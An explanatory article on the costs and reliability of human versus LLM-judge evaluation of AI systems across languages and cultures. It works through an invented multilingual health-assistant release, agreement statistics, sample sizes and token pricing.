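# Human and automated evaluation of AI systems across languages and cultures: cost, reliability and when automation is enough

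## What is being evaluated, by whom, and for what decision

Multilingual evaluation of an AI system tests, in each language, whether the system's answers are good enough for the people who will rely on them. It usually informs a decision about release. A developer wants to offer a system that works well in English in other languages, and someone must decide whether to release it in each one. That person can ask people who know the language and the subject to read a sample of answers, have a second AI model grade them, or combine the two. Human readers are slow and expensive, and hard to find for some languages. The model costs very little, but its grades are less reliable in some languages and on cultural matters.

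The following example and its figures are invented. A company has a health-advice assistant that works well in English, and it wants to release the assistant in English, French, Japanese, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. It has 1,000 answers to judge in each language, or 6,000 in all. Two expert human evaluators judge every answer. Each evaluator spends 6 minutes per answer and earns $60 an hour, so each answer costs $12 to evaluate. An AI model can grade the same answer for $0.02. The company will release the assistant in a language only if at least 85% of the answers in that language, or 850 of the 1,000, are acceptable. This release bar applies to each language separately, so a high score in French cannot make up for a low score in Telugu.

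### Test cases, rubrics and human labels

A test case is one question for the system to answer, here a message from someone with a health worry, together with whatever a reader needs to judge the reply. The rubric is the set of written criteria for that judgement. Some rubrics are a single scale for all cases. For example, *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, used a five-point scale from "irrelevant" to "fully correct".

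Evaluating health advice usually takes more than checking accuracy, because an accurate reply can still omit an important warning. For HealthBench, a benchmark (a standard collection of test cases) made up of health conversations, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of these conversations to Japan, with 1,022 criteria, or about 13 per conversation. Each criterion has positive points for something the reply should contain or negative points for an error or a danger. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria the reply meets, divided by the highest positive total available. For example, if the criteria give 5 points for telling a parent when to seek emergency care, 3 for asking the child's age and 2 for plain wording, and subtract 4 for recommending an unsuitable drug, a reply that does all four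 scores 6 out of 10. Some criteria apply in only one country, so the Japanese version replaces foreign emergency numbers with 119 and American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones.

A human label is one or more evaluators' verdict on one answer, and any automated method is checked against it. In the company's case the label is either acceptable or unacceptable, so the rubric also has to specify what number of points, or which single fault, decides between the two.

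*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise, in which AI safety institutes and other public offices jointly tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including all of the company's six except Hindi. They wrote acceptance criteria for each type of harm and reported the share of responses that met them. When an evaluator disagreed with the grading model, the evaluator's verdict stood. During the work, the group added a "not applicable" category for responses that fitted neither verdict.

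### Scoring against a fixed answer

The simplest automatic method compares the reply with a stored correct answer. This is enough for multiple-choice questions, but it can fail on short factual replies. One *VākQA* question asks which regions of India cyclones often strike, and the stored answer is the east coast. A model named four states on that coast, which is correct and more detailed, but exact matching gave it zero. Akkiraju and colleagues had five native speakers rate 400 answers and compared their ratings with several automatic scores. Exact matching reached 0.37 and the best AI grader 0.86, where 1 means ranking the answers exactly as the speakers did.

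Softer measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a reply shares with a reference text. They can work well when replies are mostly names. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a collection of questions about local knowledge, they correlated above 0.85 with human verdicts when used to compare whole systems on text questions. Health replies, though, run to paragraphs. Two good replies may share few words, and a missing "not" reverses the advice but hardly changes the overlap. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also object that these measures capture similarity of wording rather than medical correctness.

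### The LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that follows instructions, normally including the rubric, to evaluate an AI system's answers. It can give a verdict or score on a single answer, or compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. In either case, it may also be given a reference answer. Deciding whether a system meets a release bar requires scores on single answers, because the better of two answers may still be bad advice.

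*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name and its best-known result. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in English, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 evaluators, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then the leading model, agreed with the evaluators on 85% of the comparisons in which neither side declared a tie, and the evaluators agreed with one another on 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. The best-known result, "over 80%" agreement, similar to that between people, therefore applies to comparisons without ties, in English, judged by a model that has long since been overtaken.

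Researchers soon used LLM judges in other languages too, because people proficient in several languages are expensive and hard to find, as *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes. Checks on how well the judges worked in these languages lagged behind their use. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) started from 650 research papers that mention LLM judges and found only 33 that used one to evaluate answers in a multilingual setting or in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text and labelled data for training and testing models. Eight of the 33 reported no check of the judge, and three of those eight were judging low-resource languages. One team translated the MT-Bench questions into Arabic, kept the same judge, and relied on the English result as evidence that the judge worked. Another built a judge for five languages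 and compared it with human ratings only in English.

### Measuring agreement

Whether an automated judge can replace human evaluators depends on how often their verdicts match and what happens when they differ. The table uses ten invented verdicts to illustrate the usual measures, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The two evaluators disagreed on answers 7 and 9 and settled on a human label for each through discussion.

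| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Evaluator B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Human label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The agreement rate is the share of answers on which two sources give the same verdict. The judge's verdict matches the human label on eight of the ten answers, so the agreement rate is 80%. The discrepancy rate is the share on which they differ, here 20%. Vij and colleagues reported the discrepancy rate for each language.

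Agreement of 80% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would get 70%. Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), corrects for this. In the formula, p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected if each side gave verdicts at random but kept its own rate of acceptance. Here both would accept 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time and both would reject 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the time, so p_e is 0.66 and kappa is 0.14 / 0.34, or 0.41. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is what the judge that accepts everything would score.

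Cohen's kappa handles two raters, so for three or more we can use Fleiss' kappa, which *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) used to compare two people and an automated pipeline on 96 research papers. The calculation starts with the share of rater pairs that agree on each answer, averaged over all answers. In the table, evaluator A, evaluator B and the judge all agree on seven answers. They split two to one on the other three, where one pair in three agrees, so the average is 0.80. Of the 30 verdicts, 23 are acceptances, which puts chance agreement at 0.64 and Fleiss' kappa at 0.44.

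Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it suits graded scales better than yes-or-no verdicts. The correlation between the human label and the judge in the table is 0.51. Its square, R², is 0.26, which determines how many human labels a team can save by combining them with the judge's scores. A constant difference in strictness does not affect correlation. In *VākQA*, the judge Gemma-3-12B had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ratings, yet its scores were on average a third of a point too high.

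Both of the judge's mistakes in the table were accepting bad answers, an error that can matter more than others for a release decision. The judge is lenient, meaning that it accepts more answers than the evaluators do. It would rate 90% of answers acceptable, clearing the company's bar of 85%, but the evaluators accepted only 70%. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows the direction of the mistakes, so an evaluation should also report the acceptance rates of both the judge and the evaluators.

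Agreement rates and kappas need careful reading. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, pairs of physicians independently decided whether a reply met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51, and it would be odd to expect much more of a judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench. The one with the highest kappa had an agreement rate of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. Most of this gap seems to come from how ties are handled, though they attribute it to chance agreement. Their agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. The 2023 figures show how much this matters: 85% agreement without ties, against a chance level of one half, would give a kappa of about 0.70, while 66% with ties, against one third, would give about 0.49.

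Kappa has its own weakness when one verdict is rare, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out. For example, evaluators might reject only 10 of 1,000 answers, while a judge rejects nine of those ten and 20 good ones. The judge agrees with the evaluators 97.9% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.45. The remedy is to measure separately the share of good answers that the judge accepts (here 98%) and the share of bad ones that it rejects (90%). The lenient judge in the table accepts all seven good answers and rejects one in three bad ones.

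### Low-resource languages, and why language is not culture

There is no settled definition of "low-resource", and which of the company's languages qualify depends on the one used. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but authors also meant lack of money, computing tools or trained linguists. Languages with many speakers can also count as low-resource, such as Quechua, which millions of people speak in South America. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* uses a 2020 scale with classes from 0 to 5 and treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. Telugu is in class 1, Swahili in class 2, Hindi in class 4, and English, French and Japanese in class 5. Because of its age, the scale may understate the resources available today.

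Culture is separate from language, although the language of a question is often the only clue to its cultural setting. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) observes that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people from five English-speaking countries disagreed significantly on what counts as hate speech. A country can also have several languages. Hindi and Telugu are both languages of India, so two of the company's six releases largely share a national setting.

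AI models tend to link culture to language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) put the same requests for advice to models in six languages, including Hindi and Swahili, and found that the language used changed the cultural context of the answer. But a fluent answer can still have the wrong cultural context. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that factors other than fluency, such as a model's self-consistency, had more influence on its cultural fit, even in Danish and Dutch, which are each closely tied to one national culture.

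In medicine, the advice itself can differ between countries. American osteoporosis guidelines use a risk calculator with about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty more. Bui and colleagues also describe a chatbot for women in India whose answers lost marks under HealthBench criteria because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice omitted US federal law. When they asked 348 professionals whether medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to the culture, anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical and language-technology professionals were divided.

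Before anyone judges a Swahili answer, the company must therefore decide whether the standard is medical practice in Kenya, in Tanzania or in both. This decision shapes the rubric and limits the possible evaluators to people who know the language, the medicine and the country.

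## What human evaluation costs as test cases multiply

The company pays its evaluators by the hour, so the cost of one round of human evaluation depends on how many verdicts it needs and how long each one takes:

cost = languages × answers × systems × evaluators per answer × (minutes per answer / 60) × hourly pay + languages × fixed cost per language

Here "answers" means the number of answers judged from each system in each language. The fixed cost covers recruiting evaluators, translating the rubric, training the evaluators to use it and settling their disagreements.

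At the illustrative rate of $12 an answer, evaluating the 1,000 answers in each language costs $12,000 and takes 200 expert hours. One round in all six languages costs $72,000 and takes 1,200 hours. If the company releases a new version every month and tests each one in full, it spends $864,000 a year on 14,400 hours of work, which is about seven full-time jobs.

These totals leave out fixed costs, which make up a larger share of the total in small rounds. Translating the rubric into Telugu costs the same for 100 answers as for 1,000. The cost of settling disagreements is only partly fixed, because it rises with the number of disputed answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases they graded. If the company's evaluators disagreed as often, and a third expert spent 6 minutes on each disputed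 answer, the extra reviews would add $1,350 per language.

The quantities in the first part of the formula are multiplied together, so a third evaluator for every answer would add $36,000 to each round, and a second system would double the bill. The number of answers is usually the hardest of these to choose because it depends on what the company wants to be able to conclude.

### How many answers a result needs

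Evaluators see only a sample of the answers the assistant will give, so the share they accept is an estimate. Its margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of acceptable answers and n is the sample size. In about 95 samples out of 100, the true share lies within that margin of the estimate. If 90% of answers are acceptable, a margin of 3 points requires about 384 answers. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin to 1.5 points requires four times as many, or about 1,536.

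The margin of error needed depends on how close the system is to the release bar. If 90% of answers are acceptable, a sample of 384 gives a range of 87% to 93%, which is above the company's 85% bar. At 86%, the margin has to be less than one point, which takes more than 4,600 answers and costs about $55,000 per language. With the company's sample of 1,000 answers, a score of 87% would meet the bar, but its range would start at 84.9%.

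Comparing two releases is harder than measuring one. With 1,000 answers from each and about 90% acceptable, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so a fall from 90% to 88% could be due to chance. Asking both releases the same questions narrows the margin, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

Reporting results separately for each topic also multiplies the test cases. Vij and colleagues divided the 699 prompts in their English set among five types of harm, and three of the five had only 100 prompts each. If 90% of answers are acceptable, a score based on 100 answers has a margin of error of almost 6 points. Even so, testing two models in ten languages with 699 prompts would produce nearly 14,000 answers, though the actual number was slightly lower because some translations were incomplete.

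The sample size needed to detect rare harms is calculated differently. If a share p of answers are failures, the chance that a sample of n answers contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For a dangerous answer that occurs once in 1,000, that is about 3,000 answers. A team that finds no failures in n cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the company's evaluators find nothing dangerous in 1,000 Swahili answers, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300 dangerous answers a month if the assistant gave 100,000 answers a month in Swahili.

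To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 answers with no failures. One failure raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of answers, so the sample would have to grow to about 4,700. These figures assume that evaluators notice every dangerous answer. If they miss one in five, the company needs 3,750 answers with no failures found instead of 3,000.

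| Goal in each language (illustrative) | Answers | Expert hours | Cost per language | Cost for six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share acceptable to within 3 points | 384 | 77 | $4,608 | $27,648 |
| The company's planned round | 1,000 | 200 | $12,000 | $72,000 |
| Share acceptable to within 1.5 points | 1,536 | 307 | $18,432 | $110,592 |
| Within 3 points for each of five topics | 1,920 | 384 | $23,040 | $138,240 |
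| No harm as common as 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 | $36,000 | $216,000 |

A team that knows where a harm can occur can avoid much of the cost in the last row. Suppose a dangerous dosing error can arise only in questions about children's medicines, and these make up 5% of all questions. An overall rate of 1 in 1,000 would then be 1 in 50 among those questions, and 150 clean cases would be enough to rule out that rate, at $1,800 per language. The saving depends on the assumption, because testing only questions about children's medicines would miss a danger that arises elsewhere.

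Adding systems increases the work most when evaluators compare answers in pairs. Comparing each of k systems with every other takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which is 3 for three systems, 15 for six and 153 for eighteen. If the company had five candidate versions of its assistant, its 1,000 questions would require 10,000 comparisons per language, and evaluators would have to read two answers for each. Scoring each answer separately would take 5,000 verdicts per evaluator and would also show whether each version met the required standard.

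### What HealthBench and GDPval required

OpenAI's HealthBench shows how much work a large expert evaluation can take. 262 physicians in 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, according to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025). The physicians covered 49 languages and 26 specialties, according to a researcher quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

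The conversations are much less varied. Liu and Liu counted 4,248 in English (85%), 192 in Spanish and 173 in Portuguese. The other 387 are spread over 29 languages, an average of about 13 each. A system could pass all 13 cases in a language and still fail one in five in general use. HealthBench is therefore large enough to give a precise score in English, but only a rough indication in most of its other languages.

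Once the criteria are written, someone also has to decide whether each reply meets them. OpenAI gave this job to a language model, GPT-4.1, and used physicians to check it. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the data from that check contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Most cases had two physicians. At a minute per verdict, a guess that is probably low for anyone who has to read the conversation first, this would take about 1,000 physician hours.

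HealthBench reports the result as a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for "not met", so the more common verdict does not dominate. A perfect score is 1. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

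The grader thus agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. But the check covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Most of the 48,562 criteria are specific to one conversation, and using the grader on those assumes it does equally well.

Agnoli and colleagues made that assumption because they had no affordable alternative. They were evaluating the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, using 3,611 of the English questions. Testing one system in one language meant checking 41,180 criteria. They had no clinical training and considered grading by hand infeasible. At the company's rate of $60 an hour, having two experts each spend a minute on every criterion would have cost about $82,000.

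Professional work products take much longer to judge than health answers. GDPval, another OpenAI test, has 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast, from 44 occupations in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and each task went through about five human reviews (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

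Experts took more than an hour on average to make each comparison. The first time an expert graded a task, it took 109 minutes, about a quarter of the time needed to do the task itself. Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of that first grading at $86, using median wages of about $47 an hour. They note that this probably understates the market rate for such experienced people.

They ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour per comparison and the same wages, grading one model would take roughly a year of full-time work and cost roughly $94,000. Grading seven models would take about seven years of full-time work.

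Because of this expense, Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. In both figures, two judgements count as half an agreement if one is a tie and the other a win. The grader could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, and it agreed less well with experts on the output of OpenAI's stronger models. It is based on an OpenAI model, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models rate their own responses more highly. They offer the grader as a cheaper alternative to experts, but not as a full substitute.

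Clinicians can charge more per hour than GDPval's median wage. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a rate of $100 an hour for each of the 20 clinicians who wrote rubrics for judging AI-written clinical documentation. They spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 per rubric. At $100 an hour, evaluating each of the company's answers would cost $20 instead of $12, and a round in six languages would cost $120,000.

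### Cheaper schemes from machine translation

Organisers of machine translation contests have spent two decades trying to make human evaluation cheaper. The best-known contest takes place at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The 2025 contest covered 30 language pairs, such as English to Japanese, and had 60 systems to evaluate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers kept the evaluation affordable.

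Only half of the language pairs received human evaluation. The rest, including English to Hindi, had only automatic scores. In each pair with human evaluation, people evaluated about 18 systems, chosen by their automatic scores. The evaluators saw only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, and two people scored each translation.

Kocmi and colleagues also used a simpler form of annotation, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for most language pairs. In ESA, the evaluator marks each error as minor or major and gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. In MQM, which is older and more detailed, a professional translator marks each error, rates its severity and assigns it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula then turns the errors into a score.

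The company could simplify its rubric similarly, but it should not choose passages the same way. Testing the passages on which systems differ most is an efficient way to rank the systems. But a release bar is based on the share of all answers that are acceptable, and a sample chosen that way would give a distorted estimate of that share.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to save time by showing evaluators several translations of the same text side by side. Evaluators read the source once, and spotting an error in one translation helps them notice the same error in another. They still score each translation separately, so they don't need to compare every pair. In the main experiment, professional translators scored ten English-to-Japanese systems, one of them a human translator, on passages from the 2025 contest.

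| Translations shown at once | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two evaluators' scores (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 |

Showing three translations at once was best on both counts and cut the time by 31%, with most of the saving coming from the move from one translation to two. With three on the screen, the time per passage fell from 81 to 43 seconds for news but stayed at about 55 seconds for social media posts. One small side effect was that a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside it.

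In a contest with 18 systems and two evaluators, scoring half of an English test set (192 passages) produces about 6,900 scores for one language pair. At the speeds Zouhar and colleagues report, this takes about 149 hours with one translation at a time and 103 hours with three. The method would help the company only when it has several versions to evaluate, such as the current release and its replacement. If health answers gave the same 31% saving, the cost would fall from $12 to about $8.30 an answer, but that saving would need to be confirmed in a trial before it was used in a budget.

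In a smaller experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, with different evaluators and only four systems, scoring one translation at a time took 167 seconds per passage, more than twice as long as in their main experiment. They attribute the difference to the people and the systems involved. A published time per item is therefore a poor basis for a budget, and the company's 6 minutes could easily turn out to be 3 or 12. A trial that times a few evaluators on 20 or 30 answers in each language would cost little and settle the largest uncertainty in the formula.

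Another way to save is to stop spending on systems whose result is already clear. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced that it would evaluate all systems side by side and sample the weaker ones less and less as the work went on. The company could similarly end a language's evaluation early. If evaluators accepted only 60 of the first 100 Telugu answers, the true share would probably lie between 50% and 70%, far below the bar. Stopping there would save $10,800. A team that checks its results repeatedly should set a stricter threshold for stopping, because each check is another chance for an unlucky run of answers to mislead it.

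### Time and the supply of evaluators

Time is sometimes a bigger problem than money. Two evaluators who each have 20 hours a week available need five weeks to judge the company's 1,000 answers in one language. If the company releases a new version every month, the next one would arrive before they had finished.

Practising clinicians may have much less time than that. The 20 clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* each worked an average of about nine hours a month over five months. At that pace, the company would need about 22 evaluators per language, or about 130 in all, to finish a round within a month.

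A larger group also raises fixed costs, since each person has to be recruited and trained. Patwardhan and colleagues required a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten as task writers. Kocmi and colleagues had every evaluator in a language evaluate the same one-hour set of translations to detect who was unusually strict or unreliable. With 22 evaluators at $60 an hour, this check would cost $1,320 per language.

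For some combinations of language and subject, qualified reviewers may not be available at any reasonable price. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, needed two medical experts fluent in both English and the target language to review every translated item. Finding reviewers can be difficult even in a rich country with many doctors. Hisada and colleagues prepared 300 candidate cases across 15 medical specialties for their Japanese version of HealthBench. Five specialists took on the cases that matched their fields, which came to 80 of the 300.

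The supply of evaluators also affects which languages get tested and how well. Vij and colleagues chose languages in which the participating institutes had native speakers, yet most of these still had few evaluators and little cross-checking. In the 2025 translation contest, seven organisations provided the evaluators. Those for Icelandic were paid translators with 3 to 25 years of experience. For Maasai and Bhojpuri, the two lowest-resource languages, the organisers relied on bilingual speakers who had performed well on a crowdsourcing platform. These speakers can judge a translated news story, but the company's Telugu and Swahili evaluators must also recognise bad medical advice.

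Human evaluation also delays results, although the delay is hard to separate from a project's own schedule. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked systems by automatic scores in August, and the human results that replaced this ranking appeared at the conference in November. The system that came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human evaluators, so a company that chose its translation system from the August ranking would probably have chosen the wrong one.

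If the company cannot find or afford enough evaluators for a full round every month, it can make some rounds smaller. Four full rounds a year and eight smaller ones of 384 answers per language would cost about $509,000 instead of $864,000. The smaller rounds would catch a large drop in quality but could miss a fall of two or three points. The company could also have an LLM judge score every answer and people score only some of them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for how many human labels this saves.

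## What automated evaluation costs, and when it becomes cheaper

An LLM judge that costs $0.02 an answer could evaluate all 6,000 of the company's answers for $120, compared with $72,000 for human evaluators. But the company would first have to set the judge up and check it in each language, which costs far more than $120. Whether the judge saves money depends mainly on how many answers it evaluates after that.

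### What one verdict costs

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a whole word in English. Tokens that the model writes, including its reasoning before the verdict, cost more than tokens it reads. The cost of judging one answer is therefore:

cost per answer = runs × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price), added up over all the judges

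OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6 Sol. Suppose the company's judge reads 1,500 tokens of instructions and rubric and 1,000 tokens of question and answer, then writes 1,500 tokens. Reading costs $0.005 and writing costs $0.015, for a total of $0.02 per answer. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, costs five times as much per token, or $0.10 per answer.

Prices per token can mislead when the models come from different companies, because models split text into tokens differently. At the prices of $8 and $40 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement, the same verdict would cost $0.08 for the same number of tokens, a little less than with Astra. But in *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), Serval counted about 84,000 tokens in a set of English news articles with the tokenizer (the component that splits the text) of Anthropic's recent models, and 52,000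 to 54,000 with most others. If Fable 5.2 uses that tokenizer too, the verdict would cost about $0.13.

Discounts can lower the cost. The instructions and rubric are the same for every answer, so they can qualify for the price of repeated ("cached") input, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists at a tenth of the normal one. Anthropic charges half price for requests it can process in batches, which suits evaluations whose results aren't needed immediately.

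The design of the evaluation affects its cost more than these discounts do. Having three judges each evaluate an answer three times raises the cost per answer from $0.02 to $0.18. Checking 13 rubric criteria in separate requests could raise it to up to $0.26. Doing both could cost up to $2.34 per answer, or $2,340 per language.

### Why the same text costs more in some languages

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces. Developers usually build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Most of the sample is usually English, so common English words become single tokens, while a Telugu word may stay split into many. Telugu text also starts as more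 pieces per character, because each Telugu character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

The table shows how many tokens the same text needs in each of the company's languages, relative to English. The Hindi and Telugu figures come from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026), which used 2,009 translated sentences. The others come from *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026), which used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

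| Language | GPT-4's tokenizer | OpenAI's newer tokenizer | DeepSeek's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 |
| Japanese | 2.58 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 3.77 |

OpenAI introduced the newer tokenizer with GPT-4o and kept it for the GPT-5 models. Its vocabulary has about 200,000 pieces, twice as many as the older one. Telugu text now needs less than twice as many tokens as English, down from more than eight times as many. These ratios vary a little with the text used, and for Hindi on the newer tokenizer, Câmara measured 1.53 and Serval measured 1.61.

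Script explains only part of the difference. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Yoruba needs 2.37 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, although it uses the Latin alphabet. Bengali, which has its own script, needs 1.56 times as many. Serval found that French translations had 1.18 times as many characters as the English originals, and that the newer OpenAI tokenizer used 1.15 times as many tokens per character for French. Together, these differences meant that the French text needed 1.36 times as many tokens as the English.

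The sample used to build a tokenizer's vocabulary has a large effect on how many tokens a language needs. Serval built a series of tokenizers from the same amount of European Parliament text and changed only the share that was French. French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when it was 25% French.

This makes very little difference to the cost of the company's judge. If only the question and answer are in Telugu, the newer tokenizer's ratio adds about 940 tokens, or $0.002. If the rubric and the judge's reasoning are also in Telugu, the verdict costs about $0.04. Even at GPT-4's old ratio, that verdict would cost $0.17, compared with $12 for the evaluators.

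The choice of model usually affects cost more than the language does. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer-support chatbot at list prices. It was about 57,000 rupees in English and 110,000 in Telugu on GPT-4o, and about 3,600 and 5,200 on Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. They did not compare the quality of the answers.

### Judges that look things up or check an agent's work

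Some verdicts need information that is not in the answer or the rubric, such as whether a dose matches current prescribing guidance. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that search the web, run code, keep notes or divide the work among several models. Each extra step adds cost, and costs compound when later checks depend on earlier results.

Reading costs grow faster than the number of steps because the model usually has to reread everything so far at each step. If every step adds k tokens, a judge that takes T steps reads k × T(T + 1)/2 tokens in total. With 5,000 new tokens per step, 20 steps add up to 1.05 million tokens, although the final record is only 100,000 tokens long. At GPT-6 Astra's reading price, this costs $10.50 per answer, nearly as much as two experts. Caching would reduce it to about $1.95, because 950,000 of those tokens are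 repeats. Both figures exclude the tokens the judge writes and OpenAI's fees for some tools, such as search.

The extra work does not always produce better verdicts. You and colleagues compared five such judges with three that reason without outside help. On JudgeBench, which uses pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct, the best of the five scored 66.7% and the best of the three scored 67.7%. Tests with fixed pairs of answers only partly capture the value of looking things up, so a judge that checks doses could still be worth its price.

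Judging an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, also means reading a lot of text. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), Liu, Li and Tan had 16 models each attempt 100 web-research tasks. Their automated evaluation first compared each final answer with the web pages the agent had cited. It then searched the agent's record of actions for the steps connected with wrong answers, using two judges and a third verdict when they disagreed.

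The whole evaluation used 423 million tokens, or about 264,000 per task attempt. This cost $1,131, or $0.71 per attempt, at October 2026 list prices. More than a quarter of the model responses were attempts to repair badly formatted output, an expense that is easy to leave out of a budget. A person who reviewed 946 of the answer verdicts agreed with 94.5% of them.

Running the agents cost more than judging them, up to $1,812 by Liu and colleagues' estimate. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites measured costs of several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 for testing one model once on a set of software tasks. A team pays this whether people or models judge the results, so it belongs in the budget but does not affect the choice between human and automated judging.

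### Human and judge prices compared

Few studies report what they spent on both human and automated evaluation. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest comparisons, for the task of deciding whether an AI model's explanation of an image matched what the image showed. The paper puts the cost per item at $0.60 for three crowd evaluators and about $0.017 for a judge using GPT-6 Astra, a ratio of about 35 to 1. It calculates the human cost by assuming that each person spends one minute per item at $12 an hour, and it excludes recruitment and training.

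*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports the cost of human and automated labelling, though the task was labelling TikTok comments for hate speech rather than judging AI answers. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, and GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, so people cost about 77 times as much per comment. The $416 covers only about 25 seconds of work per comment, which would not be enough time to read a medical answer.

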